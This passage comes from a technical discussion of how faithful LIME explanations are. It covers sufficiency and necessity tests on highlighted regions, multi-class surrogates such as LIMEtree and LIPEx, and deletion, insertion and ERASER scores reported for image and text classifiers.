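If revealing more of an image never takes the label away, then neither of two separate sufficient regions is necessary. Suppose S₁ is sufficient and S₂ is a separate region. Hiding only S₂ leaves S₁ visible, so the label stays and S₂ is not necessary. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for such classifiers, every sufficient region therefore shares at least one pixel with every necessary one. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves a similar result for scores. The proof assumes that one of the two sets keeps its property however many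 features are added to it, and that the tolerance ε is less than half the gap between the original score and the baseline score.

Image networks don't have this property. As the ladybug photograph showed, adding a few pixels to a sufficient region can change the label. A region can therefore be necessary even when another, entirely separate region is sufficient, because the rest of the picture may interfere with that second region. The user has to run the inverse through the classifier to find out whether the highlighted region is necessary.

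### Results that should worry a user

The outcome in the last row of the table counts most against an explanation. The model no longer predicts the label when given only the highlighted region, but still predicts it when given only the inverse, so the region LIME displayed is neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction.

The inverse can keep the label when the highlighted region loses it, even with a perfect surrogate. In the earlier example of a purely additive score, the five highlighted superpixels alone score 0.30, and the inverse scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. If the strongest rival class scores 0.35 on both images, only the inverse keeps the label. Each highlighted superpixel may still have a larger coefficient than any of the others. The display is misleading because the evidence is spread across the image and five patches hold too little of it. A user can detect this without running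 the classifier again by comparing the sum of the displayed coefficients with the sum of the rest.

A second worrying result is that the network can give the inverse a label that nothing in the picture seems to justify. "Cat" was a sensible label for the inverse of the dog region, but there is no obvious reason to see a moped in what is left of the photograph labelled "ox". Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original misclassification may be the cause. The network gave "ox" a probability of only 0.29 on the original photograph, and gave "moped" 0.133 on the inverse. When most of the probability is spread over other classes, the top label is weak evidence of what the network detected.

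Classifying a third image, with every part hidden, also helps interpret the result. In the three-class dog example, the inverse was classified as "other" with a score of 0.60, and the empty image as "other" with 0.90. The inverse's label is therefore better understood as the classifier's default than as a finding about region B. If the empty image gets the original class, the sufficiency test is also uninformative, because a region with no pixels passes it. The fill can also create shapes or textures that favour a class, as a later section discusses.

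Conversely, an object that is plainly visible in the inverse may not get its own label. Vermeire and Martens describe a photograph in which a network failed to recognise a computer mouse. They removed every superpixel except those containing the mouse, and the network still didn't label the image "mouse". The dog-and-cat example assumes that the classifier can recognise the cat once the dog is gone, but an explanation of the "dog" label can't show whether this is true.

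### Which results the surrogate rules out

If the coefficients are only averages, they put very little constraint on the two tests. Nothing stronger follows unless the surrogate matches the classifier on the particular images involved. Suppose it does, for the whole input, the region alone, the inverse and the empty image. Each part then adds the same amount wherever it appears, so for any class

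f(S) + f(N∖S) = f(N) + f(∅)

where ∅ is the empty image. Any four scores that break this equation are inconsistent with an exact linear surrogate.

Suppose a classifier outputs yes when its score is at least t and no otherwise, and that it outputs yes for the whole input. Let s be the sum of the displayed coefficients and r the sum of all the others.

| Region alone | Inverse | An exact surrogate rules this out when | Reading of the picture that it contradicts |
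|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | s ≤ r | none |
| yes | yes | f(N) + f(∅) < 2t | "the classifier needed this region" |
| no | no | f(N) + f(∅) ≥ 2t | "this region was enough" |
| no | yes | s ≥ r | both |

Every row is possible in general. The last column concerns claims that LIME doesn't make, so a result can refute them even when every coefficient is correct. The third column concerns the surrogate. If the displayed coefficients sum to more than the remaining coefficients, but the classifier predicts the class from the inverse and not from the region alone, the surrogate must be wrong about at least one of those two images.

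With more than two classes, the predicted class's score determines the label only if it is above 0.5, where no other class can match it, or below 1 divided by the number of classes, where some other class must score higher. Between these values, the label also depends on the scores of other classes, which the surrogate does not model. The model could therefore label the inverse "cat", "leaf beetle" or "moped" even if the surrogate predicted its dog score exactly.

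Because every displayed coefficient is positive, an exact surrogate also requires that hiding the region lower the class's score and that adding it to an empty image raise the score, however many classes there are. If the coefficients are only correct averages, there can be exceptions. With two parts and equal weights, A's coefficient is the average of the effects of A in these two tests, each measured as the score with A minus the score without it. Since the coefficient is positive, one effect can be negative but not both. In the dog-and-cat photograph, the effects are 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, which average to the coefficient of 0.715. With 72 superpixels, the average covers so many combinations that both effects could be negative for a given region.

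The equation also shows how far a linear surrogate must be from exact. For the dog class, the scores for the region and its inverse sum to 0.95, and the scores for the whole and empty images sum to 0.62. The difference is 0.33, so any linear surrogate must miss at least one of the four scores by at least a quarter of that, or 0.0825. The fitted dog surrogate misses all four by exactly that much. Calculating this minimum error takes three extra runs of the classifier and doesn't require the surrogate's coefficients.

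The inverse is a fairer test than the region alone for a method meant to be accurate near the original input. It hides only five of 72 superpixels, so LIME's default kernel gives it a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.013 for the region alone. But LIME chooses which superpixels to hide by coin flip, so it produces a copy with exactly 67 showing as rarely as one with exactly five. The surrogate's value for the inverse is therefore extrapolated from copies with about half the image hidden, even though the inverse looks much like the original photograph.

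## When one region supports two classes

Because LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, a region that supports "dog" may support "cat" just as strongly. Region A in the three-class dog example comes close to doing so. These are the coefficients for all three classes:

| | Dog | Cat | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.325 | −0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.275 | −0.125 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Intercept | 0.0375 | 0.1375 | 0.825 | 1 |

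When A is visible, the mean score of "other" drops from 0.75 to 0.05, and the mean scores of "dog" and "cat" each rise by about 0.35. So A is good evidence that the picture shows one of the two animals, but it hardly helps to tell which. LIME highlights A in its explanations for both "dog" and "cat".

### Why the coefficients sum to zero

The probabilities of all the classes sum to 1 on every copy of the image. With equal weights, each coefficient is the difference between two mean scores, so a region's coefficients for all the classes sum to 1 − 1 = 0.

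The result still holds with LIME's kernel and ridge penalty, as long as every class's fit uses the same copies, weights, parts and penalty. Write y_k for the list of class k's probabilities on the copies, and w_k for its coefficients. Ridge regression is linear in the values it fits, so w_k = M·y_k, where the matrix M is the same for every class. Then

Σ_k w_k = M · Σ_k y_k = M · (1, 1, …, 1)

The right-hand side gives the coefficients for a score that equals 1 on every copy. An intercept of 1 and coefficients of 0 fit that score exactly and incur no penalty, because the penalty excludes the intercept. Each part's coefficients therefore sum to zero across the classes.

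With two classes, such as dog and cat, a region's coefficients are exact opposites, so a region that supports dog also favors dog over cat. With three or more, a region can support several classes at once, as long as it counts against some of the others.

Selecting features separately for each class breaks the rule that a region's coefficients sum to zero across classes. Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) object in *LIPEx* that, because LIME selects features this way, a user who explains every class may still not learn a feature's weight for all of them. In the earlier photograph of a dog and a cat, a surrogate limited to one region would keep A for dog and B for cat. A's remaining coefficients, 0.715 for dog and −0.48 for other, then sum to 0.235 because its −0.235 for cat has been dropped. The problem affects LIME's text code but not its default image code.

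### Which region decides between dog and cat

To find out what favours dog over cat, we can fit a surrogate to the difference between the two scores. This takes no extra runs of the classifier, or even a new regression. Because the fit is linear, subtracting one class's coefficients from the other's gives the same answer:

g_dog − g_cat = −0.10 + 0.05·z_A + 0.40·z_B

In the formula for the dog score minus the cat score, A has a weight of 0.05 and B has a weight of 0.40, so B, which LIME did not highlight, decides between the two classes. For A alone, the formula gives −0.05, which correctly puts cat ahead of dog, but the true difference is −0.15. The formula misses all four differences by 0.10, and its R² is about 0.80, well below the dog surrogate's 0.997. The difference would fit well if both scores did, but the cat surrogate is much less accurate than the dog surrogate.

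With the image code's defaults, a user can do this subtraction for the predicted class and any of the four classes with the next-highest scores. The result compares only those two classes, though. On its own, B gets the label "other" because it does little to rule out everything that is neither a dog nor a cat.

### LIMEtree: one surrogate for several classes

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, replace the separate linear fits with a single decision tree. Each node divides the copies according to whether one superpixel is visible, and each leaf stores the mean probability of every explained class over the copies that reach it. For a set C of two or more classes, the algorithm tries to reduce

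Σ π(z) · ½ Σ_{c in C} (f_c(z) − g_c(z))² / Σ π(z)

It keeps adding splits until this loss falls below a user-set threshold. The factor of ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1. All classes share the same splits, so the tree shows how their scores change together when a patch disappears.

The tree can also match the classifier exactly on one image per leaf. Among the copies that reach a leaf, the algorithm takes the one with the fewest hidden superpixels, runs the classifier on it, and overwrites the leaf with the classifier's probabilities. This works only if each on/off vector stands for exactly one input and the classifier always gives the same output for that input. Images with a fixed fill and texts with deleted words meet the first condition, but tabular data does not, because many different values fall in the same bin.

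To match the classifier on every copy, the tree needs one leaf for each combination of visible and hidden superpixels, or 2^d leaves for d superpixels. That takes 256 runs of the classifier with eight superpixels, and about 4.7 × 10²¹ with the 72 that quickshift produced in an earlier example. Sokol and Flach expect users to work with a small number of meaningful segments, which makes the method practical but also makes the explanation depend more on how the user segments the image. A complete tree has perfect fidelity because it is a lookup table, and it covers only copies made with the chosen fill.

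### The golden retriever and the Labrador

The journal version, Sokol and Flach's *LIMETREE* (2025), works through a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, cut into eight segments. The classifier gave 99.28% to tennis ball, 0.67% to golden retriever and 0.04% to Labrador. LIME's chart for each class shows the four coefficients that are largest in absolute size, including these:

| Segment | Tennis ball | Golden retriever | Labrador |
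|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the ball) | 0.71 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| 3 (the dog's face) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 (includes part of the ball's stripe) | 0.10 | not shown | −0.06 |
| 1 | not shown | 0.21 | not shown |

The dog's face has a positive coefficient for all three classes, including tennis ball. If we subtract the Labrador coefficients from the golden retriever ones, the difference is only 0.07 for the face and −0.01 for the ball. Segment 1 does more to separate the breeds. It isn't on the Labrador chart, where the smallest coefficient is 0.05, so its Labrador coefficient must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Its advantage for golden retriever is therefore between 0.16 and 0.26.

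*LIMETREE* argues that these charts make it hard to tell how the classifier separates the two breeds, and in particular what part segment 2 plays. They do, since segment 2's difference could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.14. But this is because the charts show only four coefficients, and subtracting one full list from the other would give the difference.

A tree two levels deep splits first on the ball. When the ball is visible, tennis ball has the highest score. When it is hidden, Labrador scores highest if the face is also hidden, and golden retriever is slightly ahead if the face is visible. But when Sokol and Flach hid only the ball, the classifier gave golden retriever 97%. The tree's near-tie is an average over many copies of the image with other segments also hidden. Overwriting that leaf with the 97% would make it correct for one image but probably far off for many others in the same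 leaf.

The averages hide much of what the complete tree shows. No segment alone keeps the label "tennis ball", not even the ball (segment 8), which has a coefficient of 0.71. The ball needs segment 1, 3 or 7 as well. If segments 2, 3 and 7 are hidden, the classifier gives golden retriever 54% with the ball still in view. Hiding the ball changes the label to golden retriever, but hiding segment 1 too changes it back to tennis ball. That last result would be hard to guess from LIME's charts, and a user who treats the ball as the reason for the label would predict it wrongly.

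### Does the tree do better than LIME?

Sokol and Flach compared the two methods on three image data sets and two tabular ones. They let LIME keep every feature. This table gives the loss for the three most probable classes together, where lower is better:

| Data | LIME | Tree at two-thirds of full depth | Tree with overwritten leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
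| CIFAR-100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Wine | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 |
| Forest Covertypes | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 |

The overwritten trees were grown to three-quarters of full depth for images and to full depth for tabular data. On the two tabular datasets, overwriting made the tree far worse than LIME, so the condition of one input per vector matters in practice.

For the top ImageNet class alone, LIME's loss was 0.037 and the tree's was 0.006. The square roots of these losses give typical errors of about 19 and 8 percentage points. The improvement is large, but *LIMETREE* understates the tree's complexity when it describes it as two-thirds of LIME's. With 12 superpixels, a linear surrogate has 13 numbers per class, while a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves, each with its own number for every class.

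The LIMEtree paper also reports a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of an image with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. LIME needed six charts to cover two classes per object, whereas LIMEtree needed one tree. The participants judged whether the presence of one object raised, lowered or did not affect the model's confidence in another. They got 25% more answers right with the tree, but all of them rated LIME easy or very easy to use and rated extracting explanations from the tree difficult or very difficult.

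Eight people are too few to establish the size of the difference. The result is still informative, because people can answer this kind of question directly from the sign of a LIME coefficient. The participants may have had the information they needed and misread it, as Sokol and Flach also suspect.

### Logistic and softmax surrogates

*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) keeps LIME's list of coefficients but replaces its linear regression with a logistic one. One version fits a linear model to the log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), and another minimises the cross-entropy between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's. Both add samples from the rarer classes until the classes are balanced, so that the surrogate isn't used to explain a class missing from its data.

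They present the result as an answer to "why this class and not the others?", but 1 − p combines all the other classes. Fitting the log-odds of dog to the four rows of the dog example, with equal weights and no balancing, gives A 2.12 and B 1.67. The surrogate still ranks A first and doesn't show that B determines whether dog or cat scores higher.

The evidence that CLIMAX is stable is better than the evidence that it contrasts classes. Its numerical tests measured stability. On four tabular data sets, each of ten inputs was explained 20 times, and the overlap between the top five features was measured. The best version of CLIMAX was more stable than LIME and two LIME variants on all four. However, all four tasks have only two classes, where LIME's coefficients already contrast one class with the other. For text and handwritten digits, the paper offers examples, such as a region that counts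 in favour of a 3 and is neutral for a 5.

LIPEx comes closer to explaining a choice between two particular classes. It fits a table of weights W, with a row for each class and a column for each feature, and turns the row totals into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(Σ_j W_kj·z_j) / Σ_m exp(Σ_j W_mj·z_j)

The difference between two rows gives each feature's effect on the log-ratio of the two classes. For the dog example, an equal-weight linear fit to log(p_dog/p_cat) gives −0.19 for A and 1.22 for B, so adding B multiplies the ratio of dog to cat by about 3.4 on average. B favours dog on both scales, but A's sign has changed from the +0.05 of the plain difference, so its tiny advantage for dog depended on the scale.

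Zhu and colleagues removed the five features that LIPEx or LIME weighted most heavily for the predicted class and checked whether the label changed. For the VGG16 image network, it changed in 87% of cases with LIPEx and 80% with LIME, but for Inception v3 it changed in 77% with both. On two text data sets, the rate was two and five percentage points higher with LIPEx. The gains are modest, and each of the three rounds used 100 inputs.

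A more distinctive test measured whether the surrogate could predict the classifier's label after features were removed. It was right in 80% to 90% of cases with one feature removed, and in 69% to 74% with five removed. A user could also make this prediction by comparing the outputs of LIME's separate surrogates, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how accurate that would be.

LIPEx explanations are longer than LIME's because they use the top five features of every class. With ten classes, the table could have 50 columns and 500 weights. The weights are also harder to read, because they describe log-ratios, which are less familiar than LIME's percentage points.

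### A test of whether each class gets its own words

In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (2022), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues introduce AIM, a method that trains a neural network on a whole data set to produce weights for every class at once. To test it, they gave a classifier only the words selected for one class and checked whether it predicted that class. On news articles sorted into four topics, it did so 55% to 85% of the time with AIM's words, depending on the topic, and 23% to 27% of the time with LIME's. LIME's word lists for two topics overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 9% for AIM.

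LIME's result looks like chance. Its four success rates sum to about 101%, as would happen if the classifier gave all four lists for an article the same label. On a hate-speech data set with two classes, LIME's lists overlapped by 67%, although with two classes a word that supports one must count against the other. The lists probably included words with large negative coefficients, which may explain why the success rates look like chance. If so, the test shows that a list of important words without their signs is a poor explanation of a particular class, but not that LIME's coefficients were wrong.

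One example is an article about a scientist publishing data on the drug Vioxx. LIME's ten-word lists for the topics "World" and "Sci/Tech" share six words, including "scientist" and "drug". A reader can't tell which topic either word favours without the signs and sizes of the coefficients.

### The case for explaining one class at a time

One defence of LIME is that it is useful to know what raises the dog score. Nanavati and Prasad accept that LIME's scores are sufficient when the user only asks why the model gave a class. For example, someone checking whether a wolf detector relies on snow wants to know whether snow raises the wolf score, even if it also raises the husky score. Some classifiers also score each label independently, so the probabilities need not sum to 1 and the labels may not be mutually exclusive, as when one photograph is both "dog" and "outdoors".

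Contrasts also leave out information. In the dog example, A rules out "other", but it contributes almost nothing to the comparison with cat. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 comparisons for each prediction, and someone has to choose which to show.

This defends the coefficients well, but it is a weaker defence of a highlighted picture labelled only with the predicted class. *LIMETREE* cites research suggesting that explaining a single class can narrow the possibilities people consider and lead them to rely too much on the model. A more accurate caption for A would be "raises dog by 0.375 on average", followed by "dog over cat: 0.05".

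## Experiments that give the explanation back to the classifier

Small constructed examples show that a classifier may not give a highlighted region the predicted label when it sees that region alone, but they don't measure how often this happens with real photographs. In an early direct test in 2020, Shah and Sheppard hid everything in each photograph except the superpixels with the largest coefficients, passed the result back to the network that LIME had explained, and counted how often the label was correct.

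### Cats, dogs and flowers

Shah and Sheppard trained one copy of Inception-v3, a 42-layer image classifier, on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and another on five kinds of flower, with 734 photographs of each. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the photographs, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every photograph had been tested. LIME divided each test image into superpixels with quickshift and ran the network on 1,000 perturbed versions of the image. The explanations contained at most 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 superpixels, all with positive coefficients. At 25 superpixels, about half of the photograph was visible.

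The network labelled every whole photograph of a cat or dog correctly. From a single superpixel it still recognised 85% of the cats, and from 25 it recognised 95%. It did much worse on dogs. It often labelled them "cat" when the explanation had few superpixels, and it frequently misclassified them with five, LIME's default. It reached 90% on dogs only with 25 superpixels.

Shah and Sheppard suggest that this is because dogs vary more than cats. There are about 400 dog breeds and only 40 to 50 cat breeds, so a patch of a dog may show a feature that the network associates with cats. A simpler possibility is that the two-class network predicts "cat" whenever an image contains little evidence. It would then classify most cat fragments correctly, but few dog fragments, whichever patches LIME picks. The experiment did not test the network on a blank image or on the same number of randomly chosen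 superpixels, either of which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The flower results are more mixed. Shah and Sheppard call their figures "precision", but their confusion matrices show that the figures are recall, the share of each class's images that the network recognised. Recall for whole daisy images was 97% (141 of 146), but the network also labelled 143 other flowers as daisies, so its precision was about 50%. Recall for daisies rose from 61% with one superpixel to 84% with 25, probably in part because the network often mislabelled other flowers as daisies.

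The network recognised only 29% of dandelions from 25 superpixels, compared with 67% from whole images. Its accuracy on tulips was also very low at every size, although it recognised 60% of the whole tulip images. For these two classes, even half of the photograph was usually not enough for the network to recognise the flower.

The network recognised more roses and sunflowers from 25 superpixels than from whole images, where it recognised 50% and 54% of them. Shah and Sheppard take this as a sign that LIME filters out noise. However, they describe generating each explanation for the correct class, whatever the network had predicted. If the network had called a rose a sunflower, the explanation would keep patches that raised the rose score and could drop the ones that had caused the mistake. The network could then label the image correctly, but this wouldn't show that the patches were sufficient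 for its original, incorrect prediction.

### Training a new network on the explanations

Shah and Sheppard's second test measures salience, their term for whether the explanations contain the information that best represents a class. They trained a new network on the explanation images made from the 5,000 test photographs of cats and dogs in a fold. For comparison, they trained another network on the same photographs with nothing hidden. They tested both on the 20,000 whole photographs from the original network's training set.

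They scored each class by its F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The comparison network got 97% for both cats and dogs. The network trained on one-superpixel explanations got 63% for cats and 53% for dogs. Training on five-superpixel explanations brought both to 90%, and larger explanations gradually raised them to 95%.

So a new network could learn to recognize dogs from five patches of a dog, even though the original network often classified those same patches as a cat. The patches contained information about dogs that the original network failed to use when the rest of the photograph was missing. One likely reason is that it had been trained only on whole photographs, so masked images were unfamiliar. The next section discusses this objection and retraining as an answer to it.

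The second test can't show that the original network relied on those patches. A dog's face would be useful training material whether or not the original network had used it, and the new network might also have learned something from five random patches. Shah and Sheppard did not train a network on random patches, so it is unclear how much of the 90% depends on using the patches LIME selected.

Sunflowers show the opposite pattern. The original network recognised 25-superpixel sunflower explanations more often than whole sunflower images, but the explanations were poor training material. The comparison network had an F-score of 56% on sunflowers, while networks trained on explanations scored 24% with one superpixel, 32% with five, and lower again with more. They mostly mistook sunflowers for daisies, which have similar centres and petals. The original network can therefore label an explanation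 correctly even when the explanation doesn't contain enough information to train another network to recognise the class.

### From a changed label to a graded score

Counting how often the predicted label stays the same treats a fall in that class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 as no change, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a failure if another class now has a higher probability. Later work therefore mostly measures how much the predicted class's probability changes.

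DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use two such scores. In the notation of the earlier sections, with S now standing for the selected words, they are

comprehensiveness = f_c(N) − f_c(N∖S)

sufficiency score = f_c(N) − f_c(S)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so a *low* value is good. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text.

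For region A in the three-class dog example, comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and the sufficiency score is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The wash-basin region from an earlier section has a worse sufficiency score, 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, yet the classifier kept the original label for that region and changed region A's label to cat. The sufficiency score and the label test rank the two regions in opposite orders because the sufficiency score uses only the predicted class's probability.

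Both scores depend on how many words the explanation contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average them over several sizes, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. If S_k is the k-th of K such sets and S_0 is empty, the average comprehensiveness is

1/(K + 1) · Σ [f_c(N) − f_c(N∖S_k)], for k = 0 to K

Some papers define comprehensiveness differently, so scores with the same name are not always comparable. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability, which would turn region A's comprehensiveness of 0.40 into 0.57.

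For images, the usual measures are the deletion and insertion curves that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed. Deletion starts with the whole image and hides its parts one by one, from the most important to the least. Insertion starts with an image that has no detail and restores the parts in the same order. At each step, the program records the predicted class's probability, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. With n parts and S_k now standing for the k most important, the areas are

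deletion = (1/n) · Σ ½[f_c(N∖S_{k−1}) + f_c(N∖S_k)], for k = 1 to n

insertion = (1/n) · Σ ½[f_c(S_{k−1}) + f_c(S_k)], for k = 1 to n

A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. In the dog example, LIME ranks A above B. The deletion curve runs through 0.70, 0.30 and 0.05, which gives an area of (0.50 + 0.175)/2 ≈ 0.34. The insertion curve runs through 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70, which gives an area of (0.225 + 0.55)/2 ≈ 0.39. Ranking B first would swap the two areas, so ranking A first is better by both measures.

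Each point on the insertion curve is the class's score when a region is shown alone, and each point on the deletion curve is its score when a region is hidden and the rest of the image is shown. The curves repeat the two tests from earlier sections for regions of every size, but they don't show whether another class scores higher.

### LIME's scores on text

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME's ranking of words with rankings by attention weights, by gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) and in random order. The table gives their averaged scores for LIME and random order.

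| Data | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Random | Sufficiency score, LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.028 | 0.000 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
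| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME did better than random order on both scores for all seven data sets. It also beat attention and gradients on both scores for every data set except Evidence Inference, where gradients came first. The classifiers for Evidence Inference and BoolQ were poor, so their results should count for less. The results as a whole are strong evidence that LIME finds words that affect a text classifier's output.

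The evidence that the words LIME selects are enough for the prediction is weaker. On e-SNLI, LIME had the best sufficiency score of the four methods, but the predicted class's probability still fell by 39 percentage points on average when the classifier saw only the selected words. Some loss is unavoidable because these texts average only 16 words or word pieces, so the smallest sets of selected words contain almost nothing.

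The words that affected the classifier also often differed from those people had marked as evidence. On movie reviews, attention agreed with the human markings much better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, with random order at 0.259), although LIME did better on both scores in the table. On CoS-E, LIME agreed with the human markings less than random order did.

Vo and colleagues ran the label test on text by giving each classifier only LIME's ten top words and checking whether it repeated its prediction for the full document. It did so for 79% of film reviews, 81% of social media posts in a hate-speech data set and 87% of news articles. LIME ranked second of five methods on the posts and third on the reviews and news articles. Their AIM method reached 93% to nearly 100%, but its training rewards word sets that preserve the prediction, an approach covered in a later section. The 87% on news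 is more impressive than LIME's other two results because the news articles had four classes, while the reviews and posts had two, so even an uninformative set of words could keep their label about half the time.

In the film reviews, the label test also missed large drops in confidence. Most reviews kept their label when the classifier received only LIME's ten words, but the log-odds of the original prediction fell by 5.74 on average. Removing those ten words and keeping the rest lowered the log-odds by only 2.25. Losing the other words therefore reduced the classifier's confidence more than losing the ten that LIME ranked as most important.

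### LIME's scores on images

Petsiuk and colleagues compared LIME with three other methods on ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM uses activations and gradients inside the network. The sliding-window method hides one square of the image at a time. RISE, their own method, scores each pixel by the class's average probability over random masks that leave that pixel visible.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
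|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

LIME came second to RISE in every column. Petsiuk and colleagues blame LIME's superpixels for the gap, but RISE also ran the network more often, 8,000 times per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 times for VGG16, while LIME ran it 1,000 times. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of an insertion area of 0.69 comes from a good ranking and how much from the network's ability to recognise many objects once a fair share of any image is visible.

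LIME did less well in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, its insertion score was 0.81, while RISE and four methods that use the network's internals all scored about 0.98. Its deletion score was 0.39, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the other methods. The survey notes that methods based on segments perform poorly on low-resolution images. A digit has few distinct patches of colour for a superpixel algorithm to separate.

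These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because VGG16 and ResNet50 are about a decade old, and the text classifiers in *ERASER* are much smaller than current language models.

### Tests on current models

Researchers still use the same tests on newer systems, but they often leave LIME out. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images in words. Because the model has no fixed list of classes, the test measures how likely its original answer remains, on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 1. The test hides or restores the top 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. On one set of 1,000 captioned photographs, Saliency-R1's deletion scores were 5.5%, 4.8% and 2.6% lower than those of the next-best method. The six baselines include Grad-CAM and several attention-based methods, but not LIME.

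*GLIMPSE* (2025) runs a similar test on large vision-language models and shows that attention rollout, a familiar method that combines attention weights across a model's layers, can do badly. Rollout's deletion score was 0.90 at 30% of the patches, so hiding the patches it ranked highest barely affected the answer. Its insertion score was −0.09 at 5%, which suggests that restoring its top patches to the blurred image made the answer slightly less likely.

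A third study, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), bears more directly on LIME's linear surrogate. It explains why models such as CLIP and SigLIP-2 score an image and a caption as matching. A Banzhaf value is a part's average effect over all combinations of the other parts, which is what LIME's coefficient becomes when all perturbed copies are weighted equally. The study's method, FIxLIP, adds terms for parts that act together. Across 1,000 inputs, it beat the alternatives on a combined insertion and deletion score where a random ranking gets 0. It also found parts whose removal increased the match score, which the gradient-based methods did not. However, its faithfulness dropped as the number of parts grew.

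*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves for six models, but it uses only seven prompts, which is too few to support a general ranking of methods.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, from September 2026, tests LIME on a ResNet-50 trained to classify scanned invoices, budgets and forms. When LIME used boxes around blocks of text as its parts, the insertion area was 0.76 and the deletion area 0.03, both very good. With quickshift superpixels, the insertion area was only 0.08. LIME can therefore do very well or very badly on the same classifier, depending on what it treats as a part.

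### Where the scores disagree

The deletion and insertion results for quickshift on documents also disagree. Of the nine ways of dividing the page, quickshift had the second-best deletion area (0.07) but the worst insertion area (0.08). A plain grid of 16 cells had a worse deletion area (0.13) but a much better insertion area (0.59).

The area under each curve is roughly the average score along it, so the correct document type averaged under 0.1 both while LIME's top patches were being removed and while they were being restored. The classifier apparently failed on nearly any page with black patches scattered over it, which would explain why both areas are small. In that case, a poor ranking would also get a good deletion score. A deletion score for patches removed in random order would have shown how much LIME's ranking contributed to the low score of 0.07, but the study doesn't report one.

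The 2021 survey shows a similar split between insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet. LIME's insertion score of 0.34 tied with SmoothGrad's for second place, behind RISE (0.50) and ahead of three other methods, including ε-LRP (0.28). But LIME's deletion score of 0.051 was the worst of the six, while ε-LRP tied for the best with 0.014.

Insertion and deletion can disagree even when the classifier is simple and the fill causes no problems. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.4 when part A, part B or both are present, and a score of 1 when part C is added. C alone gives 0. With equal weights, LIME's coefficients are 0.45 for C and 0.35 each for A and B, so it ranks C first.

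| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion area | Deletion curve | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.43 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.63 |

LIME's ranking has the best possible deletion area, and the other ranking has the best possible insertion area. Hiding C lowers the score immediately, whereas hiding A has no effect because B can replace it. But A raises the score when shown alone, while C does not. No ranking can be best on both measures, so a low insertion area here wouldn't mean that LIME had made an error.

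The size of the parts also affects the results. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid its method used to explain MobileNetV2 on 1,000 ImageNet images. A finer grid slightly improved the deletion area, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened the insertion area, from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion is the paper's preferred measure because it starts near the original image, while insertion starts from a black one. That is reasonable for judging whether the parts are necessary, but only insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

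The same score can rank explanation methods differently depending on the fill. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with different fills, including black, mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion changed greatly with the fill, both on the ResNet50 and on a vision transformer. The ranking by insertion was steadier on the ResNet50, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area as a remedy, but this did not remove the dependence on the fill.

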